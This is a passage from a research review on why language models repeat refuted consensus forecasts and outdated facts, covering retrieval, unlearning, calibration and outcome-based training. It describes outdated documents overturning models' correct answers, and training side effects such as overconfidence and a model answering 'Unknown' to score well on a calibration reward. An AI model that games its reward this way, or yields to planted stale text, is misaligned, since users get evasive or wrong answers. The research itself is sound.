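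These results don't show that the economists were right, and the researchers warn that their measure doesn't separate agreeing with the economists from being correct. If the panel voted on ten propositions and events later proved the majority wrong on two, a model that copied every majority vote would score 100 percent while repeating both errors. A model that knew all ten outcomes would score 80 percent.

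The same problem affects the paper's calibration results. By its measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists, but it counted an answer as accurate only if the answer matched the majority. An economist who was confident, in the minority and later proved right would make the human panel look overconfident.

The votes would still be useful for a proper test because they are dated and the economists rated their own confidence. A researcher could take the propositions that later data clearly settled and match those that a large majority got wrong with similar ones that a large majority got right.

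### Retracted research

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had no internet access, but their training text ran to at least mid-2024. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82 percent of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 percent, and DeepSeek R1 88 percent.

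The models had learned something about retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would have produced less than one such match. They wrongly called a sound paper retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But in many of the wrong answers, the stated reason was that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were relying on the text in front of them instead of what they had learned.

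The test doesn't show that the models treated the papers' findings as true. A model might have learned that scientists had rejected a claimed superconductor without linking this to the retraction of a particular article. A retraction also doesn't always refute a paper's claim. In the superconductor case, the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials and the reliability of the data.

If a model has learned a false claim, one possible remedy is to remove it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and other claims from computer science and medicine. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and then tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims themselves, the model should have failed on both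 sets.

One method, *gradient difference*, lowers the probability of answers the model should forget while maintaining the probability of answers it should retain. Another, *negative preference optimisation*, treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers about the retracted papers after training on the first set, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

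| Model and method | First set | Second set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8% → 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% | 64.8% → 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimisation | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

With gradient difference, exact answers to the questions used in training fell by 43 points for OLMo and 17 for Llama, though both models still answered many of them correctly. On the second set, they fell by only about 6 points for OLMo and 1 for Llama. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings without removing the claim itself. In the last row, the forgetting did extend to the second set, but the model also lost almost 14 points on general knowledge, so this looks more like broad damage than the removal of particular claims.

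The researchers had used OLMo to check the questions and dropped claims for which too few questions passed, so the high starting scores don't mean that models repeat nearly 90 percent of retracted claims. The journals also retracted the papers after 2024, which may have been too late for the training text to include the retractions.

Removing a refuted consensus from a model would be a poor remedy even if it worked perfectly. A model with no trace of the 2021 inflation forecast could no longer repeat it, but it also couldn't explain what economists had expected or why they were wrong.

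## Does retrieval reduce it?

Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers, without changing the model itself. How much this can help depends on whether the outcome is already known. If someone asks a chatbot with web search how fast US prices rose in 2021, it can find the official figure and years of articles about the failed forecast. But no page contains the answer to a question about next year's inflation, so a search can only return what economists currently expect, which may also turn out to be wrong.

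### When the outcome is known

The tests of this case use rules, guidelines and facts that changed, not old forecasts. The most encouraging result comes from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and which services a doctor may bill. Ten models answered the questions with live web search in July 2026 and scored between 84 and 95 percent. Every model did better than it did without search, where scores ranged from 51.5 to 82.2 percent, though the scoring was slightly different. Search also helped on questions designed so that the easiest answer to find online was out of date or applied to another country, although Epstein had expected it to make those answers worse.

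Old rules were a common source of error without search. The ten models gave 571 wrong answers. Of the 153 that Epstein could classify, 66 percent gave a superseded Australian rule, 22 percent gave another country's rule and 12 percent gave a value found in no rule at all. The 418 unclassified answers might divide differently. In one case, a vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults had recently changed. All 28 models in the full benchmark got it wrong without help, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. With the current rule in the prompt, all 28 were right.

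Clinical rules are well suited to search because official bodies publish the current version. But Epstein's answer key for a question on rheumatic fever used a 2017 review, although a 2020 guideline had replaced that advice. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and the benchmark marked them wrong until Epstein corrected the key.

The outcomes of well-known forecasts also seem easy to find. In *ForecastGym*, Tao and Li (2026) saved search results for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were open, then ran the same searches again after the events. For up to 92 percent of the questions, the new results effectively revealed the outcome, even with filters meant to exclude later pages. This leakage spoils a test of forecasting, but someone asking about a past forecast needs that information. However, prediction markets favour events that many people follow. If nobody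 reported a forecast's failure, the model would have to look for official data instead.

### When old and new documents disagree

A search about a failed forecast can return the forecast as well as the correction. In the earlier example of 900 forecasts and 100 corrections, ten articles picked at random would include no correction 35 percent of the time. Search engines don't pick at random, but matching a question's words does little to separate old pages from new ones. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Without weighting by date, its top five results included an outdated page for 88 percent of questions and a current one for 87 percent.

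Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested models that received only the old document. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval. On the medical questions, a single line giving the old recommendation and its year made Qwen2.5-7B change 37 percent of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B 30 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the figures rose to 75 and 66 percent. The lower figures are the better measure of the problem, because a model that changes its answer in the second case is partly following that instruction.

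One outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, although this figure appears among results for prompts that included an instruction to follow the document. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current recommendation instead, with the same instruction, six open models answered at least 86 of 87 questions correctly. The models' tendency to follow whichever document they received probably explains much of the difference from Epstein's results, since a model with live search can read several pages and look for a newer one. Epstein did not test the effect of supplying an outdated rule.

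Ouyang and colleagues tested models that received both current and outdated passages. They told the models the current date and when each passage had last changed, and instructed them to prefer the most current information. The table shows results for one current passage and two irrelevant ones, with and without an outdated passage. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Passages supplied | Llama-70B: correct | Llama-70B: wrong | Qwen-7B: correct | Qwen-7B: wrong |
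|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage | 93% | 4% | 77% | 4% |
| One outdated passage, most relevant first | 81% | 15% | 54% | 20% |
| One outdated passage, newest first | 88% | 9% | 41% | 36% |
| One outdated passage, oldest first | 74% | 20% | 62% | 13% |

Including one outdated passage increased Llama-70B's errors about threefold or more, except when the newest passage came first. That order was the worst for the smaller model, Qwen-7B. Llama-70B may give more weight to earlier passages and Qwen-7B to later ones, so no single order suits both. Both models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

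A failed forecast might be easier for a model to discount than an outdated fact. "Inflation will fade" is visibly a prediction, whereas an old page naming a former office-holder can look current. But some retrieval systems summarise articles before the model answers, which could remove the wording that shows a claim is a forecast.

### When nobody knows the outcome yet

Retrieval usually improves forecasts on open questions, partly by helping models catch up with informed opinion. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested eight recent models on events from 1 July 2026, with retrieval limited to pages published before then. Retrieval improved every model's Brier score. On the 54 questions also listed on the betting site Polymarket, all eight models did worse than the market price when they had no retrieval. With retrieval, the leading models matched the market, and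 the best three did slightly better.

The researchers had blocked known prediction-market sites, so the models probably reached a similar view by reading the same news rather than by copying the price. This improves their forecasts on average but does not protect them when the shared view is wrong. The paper lists following a mistaken public consensus as one of three recurring errors. With or without retrieval, the models did worse on average than a constant 50 percent forecast on about a quarter of all questions.

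The benefit also depends on what the search finds. In *Hindcast* (2026), retrieval lowered the Brier scores of eight of nine models. The median gain in accuracy was 14 percentage points on questions that its archive covered well, but accuracy hardly changed where the archive had nothing relevant. Tao and Li found that switching search services could change a model's Brier score by 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models they tested.

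Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that news made models' forecasts more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others. They put 150 questions from prediction markets to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question's date. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

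| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all fields, accuracy fell only slightly, from 64 to 62 percent. The harm varied by field. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 68 percent in technology and rose from 52 to 56 percent in entertainment. Each field had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by 4 points, and some of these differences could easily be chance.

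The published Brier scores are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it assigned a probability of at least 50 percent to each answer it chose, the worst possible score would be (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34. The scoring may have treated confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

### The tariff forecast

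One question, dated 11 April 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June, which they did not. Karkar and Chopra write that the model correctly answered no without news, then switched to yes after reading headlines that called a rise to 150 percent "likely". However, the full record in their appendix shows that the model answered no both times, though its probability of yes rose from 12 to 42 percent. This increased the squared error about twelvefold, from 0.12² = 0.014 to 0.42² = 0.176.

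The forecast of 42 percent wasn't necessarily worse reasoning, since a single event can't show which probability was more sensible. The snippets reported that tariffs had already reached 125 or 145 percent that month. Without the snippets, the model treated any general tariff above 150 percent as extremely unlikely. Its forecast came closer to the outcome partly because it lacked information about a dramatic change in policy.

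The answer did change in another example. On 11 June 2025, with the S&P 500 close to 6,000, the question was whether it would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave this a 34 percent chance. Given news of the index's recent rise and strategists' higher targets, it gave 54 percent and answered yes, which was wrong. This resembles the extrapolation Bybee found in GPT-3.5's responses to period headlines, but it is again only one case.

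### More articles, higher probabilities

With small models, retrieval can make forecasts worse overall. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave 500 resolved questions to two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and let them search 17.4 million news articles from before each forecast date. Retrieval worsened Qwen2.5-7B's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.192 to 0.226.

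The reason was mostly a general rise in the probabilities. Only 15 percent of the events happened, but Qwen's average forecast rose from 33 percent without retrieval to 49 percent with it. A Brier score can be split into two parts:

Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the errors

The first part rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 without retrieval to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116 with it, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worsening. The articles made Qwen slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but almost any coverage of a possible event led the model to give it a higher probability. Lu and Zhang also note large errors where genuine news suggested the wrong outcome, such as reports of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump.

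The labelled source of an article made almost no difference to how far the forecast moved. When the researchers gave the same test articles different source labels, the average forecast moved by 0.215 for major news agencies, 0.212 for obscure websites and 0.214 for the most common outlets in the archive. Showing a small model who published a claim is therefore unlikely to make its forecasts more cautious.

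*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how open models with up to 8 billion parameters change their forecasts after a news report. It compared these changes with changes in the crowd's forecast on Metaculus, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's movement (up, down or unchanged) in only 22 to 35 percent of cases, and random guessing would give 33 percent. These results are weaker than one would expect from the paper's conclusion that the models often move in the right direction but not far enough.

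The answer format may explain part of this. The models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 60 to 62 percent, yet even a small move by the crowd counted. When Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction, the best model matched the crowd 49 percent of the time. With all the earlier news added, agreement fell from 35 to 32 percent for one of the larger models and from 34 to 30 percent for another.

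Some systems give the model the experts' view directly. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), several models' recommendations followed analysts more closely when the analysts' reports on companies included their ratings. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 models forecast companies' earnings per share, either directly or as an adjustment to the analysts' average. Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1 to 59.5 percent but also increased the error against the earnings companies later reported.

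### Dates, later text and separate judgements

Ahmed and colleagues found that showing the date of each document does little on its own, though it is a sensible start. They asked about each of 50 old recommendations twice, dating one question to when the recommendation applied and the other to after it had lapsed. A model that handled dates perfectly would give the old answer every time in the first case and never in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

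| Model | Dates only | A sentence stating when the advice lapsed | The same information in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models could apply the rule once they had it, but they seldom worked it out from the dates. For a forecast, the equivalent would be stating when the outcome became known, for example "The full-year figure for 2021 came out in January 2022, so anything earlier is a prediction." Nobody seems to have tested this, but that date should be easier to supply than the date on which medical advice lapsed, because most forecasts name the period they cover.

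Which date the model is given also matters. A system may record when it downloaded a page rather than when someone wrote it, so a forecast from 2021 could carry a date from 2026. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of 595 Wikipedia pages, with each version's true revision time and a collection date. In one example, the older version listed an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins.

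Oh and colleagues then swapped only the collection dates, so that the older version of each page carried the date in the question. Accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points in five open models. In a smaller set of pages, telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. The swap had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so this may be less of a problem for the strongest current models. Leaving out the collection date would avoid the problem for all models.

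Favouring newer pages reduces old text but can also remove useful text. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88 to 50 percent, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87 to 70 percent. Ahmed and colleagues tried a similar method on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The share of correct answers that the documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but changed little when they were missing.

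For forecasts, the retrieval system only has to favour text written after the outcome, not the newest text. An article from 2022 can report inflation in 2021 as well as one from 2026 can. In the toy example, this rule would remove all 900 forecasts and keep all 100 corrections. Real articles written after the event may still repeat the old claim, so the model should also check the official figure.

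The third choice is to have the model judge each document separately. Lu and Zhang had Qwen make one forecast per article and one without any article, then took the median. This improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because having many articles no longer pushed the probability up, but the score was still worse than the 0.159 Qwen achieved with no articles.

When combining documents about a past event, a model should decide whether each one predicts the outcome or reports it, and rely on the reports even when the predictions outnumber them. If eight pages from early 2021 predict inflation of 2 percent and two later ones report 7 percent, taking the median would wrongly give 2 percent.

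## Do better calibration and training on outcomes reduce it?

Retrieval can't correct a forecast whose outcome nobody knows yet, but a model can state the forecast with less certainty. Researchers have tried to do this by adjusting models' probabilities and by training models on how events turned out. Both methods usually bring a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right. There is much less evidence that they help a model identify which consensus forecasts are wrong, and none of the main studies measured how often a model states a refuted forecast as fact.

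### Ten forecasts that fail together

Suppose an economist makes ten forecasts a year about things like wages, interest rates and car prices, and gives each a 70 percent chance. All ten depend on supply chains recovering by the summer. That happens in seven years out of ten, and every forecast comes true in those years and fails in the other three.

Over many years, 70 percent of the forecasts come true, so the economist is perfectly calibrated. The long-run Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the same as if the forecasts were independent. But with the shared assumption, there is a 30 percent chance that all ten forecasts fail in the same year. If they were independent, that chance would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

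A model could therefore be well calibrated and still be wrong about nearly everything in a year like 2021.

Calibration also doesn't show which forecasts will fail. In the earlier test with 120 fulfilled forecasts and 80 refuted ones, a model that declared all 200 certain would have a Brier score of 0.40. Giving each one a 60 percent probability instead would make it perfectly calibrated and improve its score to 0.24. The benefit is that the model would no longer present 80 false forecasts as certain. But it would still give true and false forecasts the same probability, and it could only get below 0.24 by telling some of them apart. It would also hedge about past events whose outcomes it could have learned, when the best answer is usually to say what happened.

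### Correcting probabilities without retraining

The easiest remedies leave the model unchanged. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tried two of them on hypotheses from biology, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one cancer cell line. A model read up to 16 results from other experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they had withheld from the model, and they chose the hypotheses so that half were true.

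Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74 percent of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have received by always answering 50 percent.

Telling the models to start from the base rate of 50 percent improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. A similar prompt for old forecasts might state that 60 percent of them came true. This could make a model more cautious, but it contains no information about any particular forecast, and it might also make the model worse at ranking true forecasts above false ones.

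The other remedy, *Platt scaling*, corrects the probabilities after the model has given them:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

One calibration method takes the log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by b and adds a. Researchers choose a and b to fit cases with known answers. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a probability of 90 percent becomes 75 percent, and one of 80 percent becomes 67 percent. Any positive b keeps the probabilities in the same order, so a model that gave 90 percent to a prediction that failed and 80 percent to one that came true would still rate the failed one higher after the correction.

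Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of a model they had trained for the task but left the ranking unchanged. Platt scaling also needs similar cases with known answers. Those exist for old forecasts, but values of the parameters a and b that suited the calm years before 2021 could have been badly wrong for 2021.

### Evidence strength that models don't state

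A model's activations might contain more information than its answers about how well supported a claim is. Tayebi Arasteh, whose data include the 395 reversed medical claims, tested this in 22 open models. Each claim had one of four grades for the strength of its evidence, from high to very low. A simple classifier predicted the grade from a model's activations with a median accuracy of 47 percent. When asked for the grade directly, the models were right only 22 percent of the time, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

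The 47 percent is below the 48.5 percent that always answering "low" would have scored, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the activation classifier scored 71.8, so the activations contain some information about the grades. But a classifier that used only the wording of the claims scored 78.9, and the activation classifier fell to 52 on claims from a grading system outside its training data. Most of the signal seems to come from the vocabulary that goes with each grade.

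Reading out this signal could backfire for reversed advice. Nearly all the reversed practices carry the high grade they seemed to deserve before the reversal, so a classifier that learned the grades well would rate them highly. Those ratings would accurately reflect medical opinion at the time, but they wouldn't show that the advice had failed. On a set of claims built so that evidence strength was unrelated to truth, the signal for evidence strength predicted truth no better than chance.

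The readout is better suited to finding claims that never had much support. It could be useful for a claim based on one small trial, but a refuted consensus usually had plenty of apparent support.

### Training on what happened next

Training on outcomes changes the model itself. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used the following procedure:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect news articles published before it.
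2. Write a yes-or-no question about an event that will be settled after that date.
3. Give the model only the earlier articles and have it reason its way to a probability, in four separate attempts.
4. Have a second model, with access to later news, determine whether the event happened.
5. Score each attempt against the result.
6. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to reason as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to reason as it did in the others.

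The score in step 5 is the *reward*. *Future-as-Label* used a logarithmic reward, while some other studies use the Brier score with its sign reversed. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the two are

log reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Brier reward = −(p − y)²

Both are proper scoring rules. Suppose the cutoff is February 2021 and the question is whether US consumer prices will rise by more than 4 percent that year. They rose by nearly 7 percent, so the answer is yes. Four attempts might score as follows:

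| Forecast | Log reward | Compared with the average | Brier reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −1.04 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.35 | −0.81 | −0.13 |
| 20% | −1.61 | +0.35 | −0.64 | +0.04 |
| 40% | −0.92 | +1.04 | −0.36 | +0.32 |

Under either reward, training would favour the reasoning that led to 20 and 40 percent. The rewards differ most on extremely confident forecasts. In 2021, the Philadelphia survey's panel gave high core inflation a 0.07 percent chance. A forecast like that would get a log reward of −7.3, more than 4 points below that of a 5 percent forecast, but its Brier reward would be only 0.1 lower. A log reward therefore trains a model much more strongly to avoid near-certainty.

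Training on a single outcome can reward luck. If prices had stayed low, training would have favoured the opposite attempts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome may also teach a model to produce reasoning that justifies the result, instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time.

No current model could learn from the 2021 example in this way, because its training text already contains the answer. The events must come after the model's knowledge cutoff, and even then the question can reveal the outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write questions from news articles and found that over 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on the questions before they fixed this made their model worse at forecasting.

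### How a good reward can produce overconfidence

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) was the forerunner of *Future-as-Label*. It used the Brier reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. The forecasts of some early versions became more extreme. In one version, 39.3 percent of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1.

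The likely cause was a common training step that takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a model forecasts an event twice, at 90 and 98 percent, and such events happen 80 percent of the time. The 98 percent forecast earns a Brier reward that is 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.15 lower if it doesn't, so the 90 percent forecast does better on average, as it should.

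After the division, however, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The bolder forecast scores better four times out of five, and how badly it does the fifth time no longer matters, so training pushes the model towards forecasting 98 percent. When the researchers dropped the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts fell in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale. *Future-as-Label* and Chandak and colleagues also leave out the division.

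On 1,265 later questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. That version combined seven forecasts per question, which accounts for part of the gain. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model was still clearly less accurate than the consensus of people betting on the events.

A betting simulation gives the best evidence on whether such a model can still spot some of the crowd's mistakes. For each question, the simulation bet on the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if the probability was below, paying one cent extra per bet to cover costs. It made $52 over 1,265 bets, whereas it would have lost about $13 if the market prices had been right on average and the model's disagreements with them had been worthless.

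The result suggests that the model sometimes disagreed with the crowd for good reason. But o1 made $39 without training on these outcomes, so most of this ability may not come from the training. The simulation also used the last quoted prices, which could have been out of date in markets with little trading.

### Where the gains come from

*Future-as-Label* reported larger improvements after training Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. It tested the model on 500 other generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

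| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts before training | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

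The Brier score improved by 27 percent on the Metaculus questions and by 19 percent on the generated ones. The starting score of 0.247 was barely better than always answering 50 percent. But the trained model beat a model about seven times its size, and taking the median of several forecasts produced a much smaller gain.

The researchers state that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is hard to confirm, because Chandak and colleagues found no official cutoff for the Qwen3 models, which gave inconsistent dates when asked. The models came out in April 2025, and the training questions date from July 2024 to January 2025, so the model's pretraining data may already have included some of the answers.

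Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later helped explain what this kind of training improves. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five proper scoring rules as rewards. They tested it on 965 held-out questions, of which 28.5 percent resolved "yes". One was whether the report for March 2026 would show that US consumer prices had risen at least 4 percent in a year.

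They also estimated how much of the gain came from each of three sources. *Bias* is the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average, *noise* is random variation between forecasts, and *information* is how closely the forecasts track what will happen.

| Measure | Before training | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
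| Chance of ranking a "yes" event above a "no" event | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Estimated gain from less bias | | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Estimated gain from less noise | | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Estimated gain from more information | | 1.3% | 3.7% |

The last three rows are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. With either reward, more than half of the estimated gain came from reduced bias. Much of what the model learned was to lower its probabilities in general, because most events in such questions don't happen. Only the information part would help it tell a mistaken consensus from a sound one, which accounted for about an eighth of the gain with the log reward and over a third with the Brier reward.

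The Brier reward kept its advantage in information when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three different random seeds, but the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score in those runs. The choice of reward may therefore matter for this subject, because a log reward penalizes false certainty more, while a Brier reward may teach a model more about which events will happen. This evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

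The prompt in this study included an instruction to treat established facts in the articles as true, but predictions and expert opinions as evidence to weigh. This is close to the distinction between assertion and attribution. The trained and untrained models both received the instruction, so comparing them doesn't show whether it helped.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained to search for its own evidence. After training on about 2,100 questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it gave a usable forecast almost every time, up from 79 percent of the time. These were the model's largest and most reliable gains.

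Training may also correct how strongly a model reacts to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change the outcomes justified. Before training with a Brier reward, a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning changed its log-odds about eight times as much as it should have. After training, its changes were close to the right size. This could help with old news, because a model that overreacts may become almost certain of a consensus after reading a few articles that repeat it.

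### From short forecasts to ordinary answers

All this training uses questions with clear answers that arrive soon. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* looked ahead by days or several weeks, and those in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by 7 to 90 days. For this training to correct refuted consensus, its gains must carry over to past events, longer horizons, explanations and ordinary conversation. There is encouraging evidence that they carry over to past events, but very little that they carry over to the other three.

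Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions, most of them answered by a name or place. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This is the closest evidence to a test of neutral questions about the past. The researchers suggest using the better probabilities to prevent false statements, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10 percent.

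That rule would catch guesses about obscure facts, where there is little relevant training text. A refuted consensus may be harder to catch, because a great deal of training text supports the wrong answer. If the model assigned 90 percent confidence to the old inflation forecast, the rule would not catch it.

The same study found that rewarding calibration alone can lead a model to avoid answering. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier part, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. When they rewarded only correct answers, its calibration was so poor that it would have scored better by giving every answer zero confidence. Combining the two rewards cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4 percent and gave the best results overall. For old forecasts, too, a reward would have to encourage correct statements of outcomes as well as low confidence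 where the model is likely to be wrong.

Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third. The model's calibration carried over, but its ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones did not. Measured by Brier score, it kept 70 percent of the fully trained model's performance in one area but only 26 percent in another. The researchers acknowledge that calibration may have carried over partly because half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that learned this proportion in two areas could apply it in the third. Consensus forecasts in economics and medicine are unlikely to fail equally often, so a proportion learned in one field may not apply to the other.

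Chandak and colleagues checked long-range forecasts, about events up to 2028, for consistency because most of the outcomes are still unknown. Training improved one set of consistency measures by 44 percent and another by 19 percent. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, giving low inflation a 93 percent chance and high inflation a 7 percent chance is consistent even if inflation turns out to be high. Bini and colleagues found that larger models forecast the next value in a series well but misjudged values five steps ahead, which is another reason not to assume that short-term gains extend to longer horizons.

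*AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to forecast the same event at several dates before it resolves, and scores each forecast against the outcome. This gives the model practice at updating its forecasts as news arrives. But all the forecasts of an event share one outcome, so the method doesn't add independent examples of a consensus failing.

Explanations are harder still to check against outcomes, because there is no set date on which they will be proved right or wrong. Researchers could turn some into forecasts, such as whether a trial will find that a treatment works, and Igoe and colleagues' hypotheses are of this kind. But no single result would settle how much of 2021's inflation came from supply problems.

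Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose training models on vaguely worded questions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. The target would be a model's forecast from a later date, when more is known. This would work if opinion had moved closer to the truth by then, but otherwise it would reinforce the error. Doctors still blamed stress for ulcers in 1980, so a model trained this way on that year's views would have learned to blame stress too.

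Chatbots rarely give probabilities in ordinary conversation. Outcome training rewards a number at the end of a chain of reasoning, and it could have little effect on how a model writes a paragraph about the economy in 2021. A model might give the old forecast a 40 percent chance when asked for a number, yet state it without qualification when asked to describe the period. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

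### Correlated outcomes and rare failures

The problem of the ten forecasts also affects training. If most of the training questions come from a period when the consensus held, a model may learn to trust it. Lee and colleagues, who favour training on a much larger scale, acknowledge that many economic indicators move together and that a model trained only during a boom may do badly in a recession. The questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* covered only July 2024 to January 2026.

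More questions don't necessarily solve this. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates an average of 2,047 questions a day and trains a model on the results as they arrive. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then for estimating how often such events happen they are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. At a correlation of 0.01, 2,047 questions are worth about 95. At 0.05 they are worth about 20, and no number of further questions with the same correlation could raise that figure above 20. Questions about unrelated subjects would be much less correlated, so the limit matters most for groups such as economic forecasts for the same year.

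Lee and colleagues reply that training could draw on far more varied data. They propose adding public databases of economic, health and climate statistics, choosing series that don't move together, and expanding training sets from about 10,000 questions to more than 100,000. This should reduce the correlation between subjects, but the new data still won't include a recession if none has happened since the model's cutoff.

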